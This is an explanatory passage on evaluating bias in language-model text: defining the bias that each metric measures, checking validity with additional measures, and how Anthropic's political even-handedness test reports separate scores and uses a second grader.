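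Defining the bias each metric measures also helps to explain why metrics disagree. If two metrics use the same definition and give different results, at least one of them probably has a technical problem. If they use different definitions, both results may be correct. Without definitions, the evaluator can't tell these cases apart.

Measurement theory still requires additional metrics. Testing for convergent validity requires a second measure of the same construct. Testing for discriminant validity, or whether a metric avoids accidentally measuring something else, requires a measure of a different construct. For example, Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing scores for demeaning text with scores for negative sentiment. If the scores are nearly identical, the metric for demeaning text may just be detecting negativity.

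Jacobs and Wallach add that comparing one measure with another is useful only if the other measure is valid. They give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, using arrests as a proxy for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other software that uses arrests, but all of these scores would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people as crimes.

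It is reasonable to object to starting with a definition, because people may never agree on one and a narrow definition could cause an evaluator to overlook unexpected biases. By comparing all the words in the texts, Mickel and colleagues found differences in wording that a short list of predefined stereotypes could have missed. Wallach and colleagues accept that evaluators may need to revise their definitions as they work. They also want help writing them from members of the affected groups, who might point out, for example, that calling disabled people "inspirational" can be demeaning. They argue for this method but do not test whether it produces better evaluations.

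Combining several metrics works best with a definition of bias. The definition determines which metrics to include and how to combine them, and evaluators can use additional metrics to test whether each one measures what the definition describes. They can then use exploratory metrics to look for biases the definition left out, as long as they label those metrics as exploratory and confirm any finding on new texts.

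### What Anthropic reports about its models

Developers publish some bias results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists three bias and integrity evaluations: political even-handedness, the BBQ benchmark and election integrity. Anthropic listed the same three in a June 2026 system card.

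Of these, the test of political even-handedness comes closest to testing free text with several metrics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the aim as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test sends a model pairs of requests from opposing points of view, and another model grades the responses. Developers also have a commercial reason to run such tests, because they face new US government procurement rules and public complaints about bias (Fortune, 2025).

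Anthropic did not combine the results into one score. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives these figures for four of the models in the 2025 test:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 3–5% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% | 3–5% |

Llama 4 was by far the least even-handed of the four models, but it acknowledged opposing views slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which a single score would have hidden. The separate refusal rates show that Grok 4 did not achieve its high even-handedness by declining to answer.

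A model grades responses on all three metrics, so the metrics could share its errors. To check this, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a manual check found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders were using different definitions of even-handedness, which Anthropic discovered only by using a second grader and a human reader.

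This test compares political views rather than social groups. BBQ covers social groups, but with multiple-choice questions. The contents of the September card list no separate test of how the model describes women, ethnic groups or religious groups in free text, whether at the level of words, sentences or distributions. BBQ cannot replace such a test, because the models Guey and colleagues studied answered BBQ almost entirely neutrally but did not describe people as neutrally in free text.
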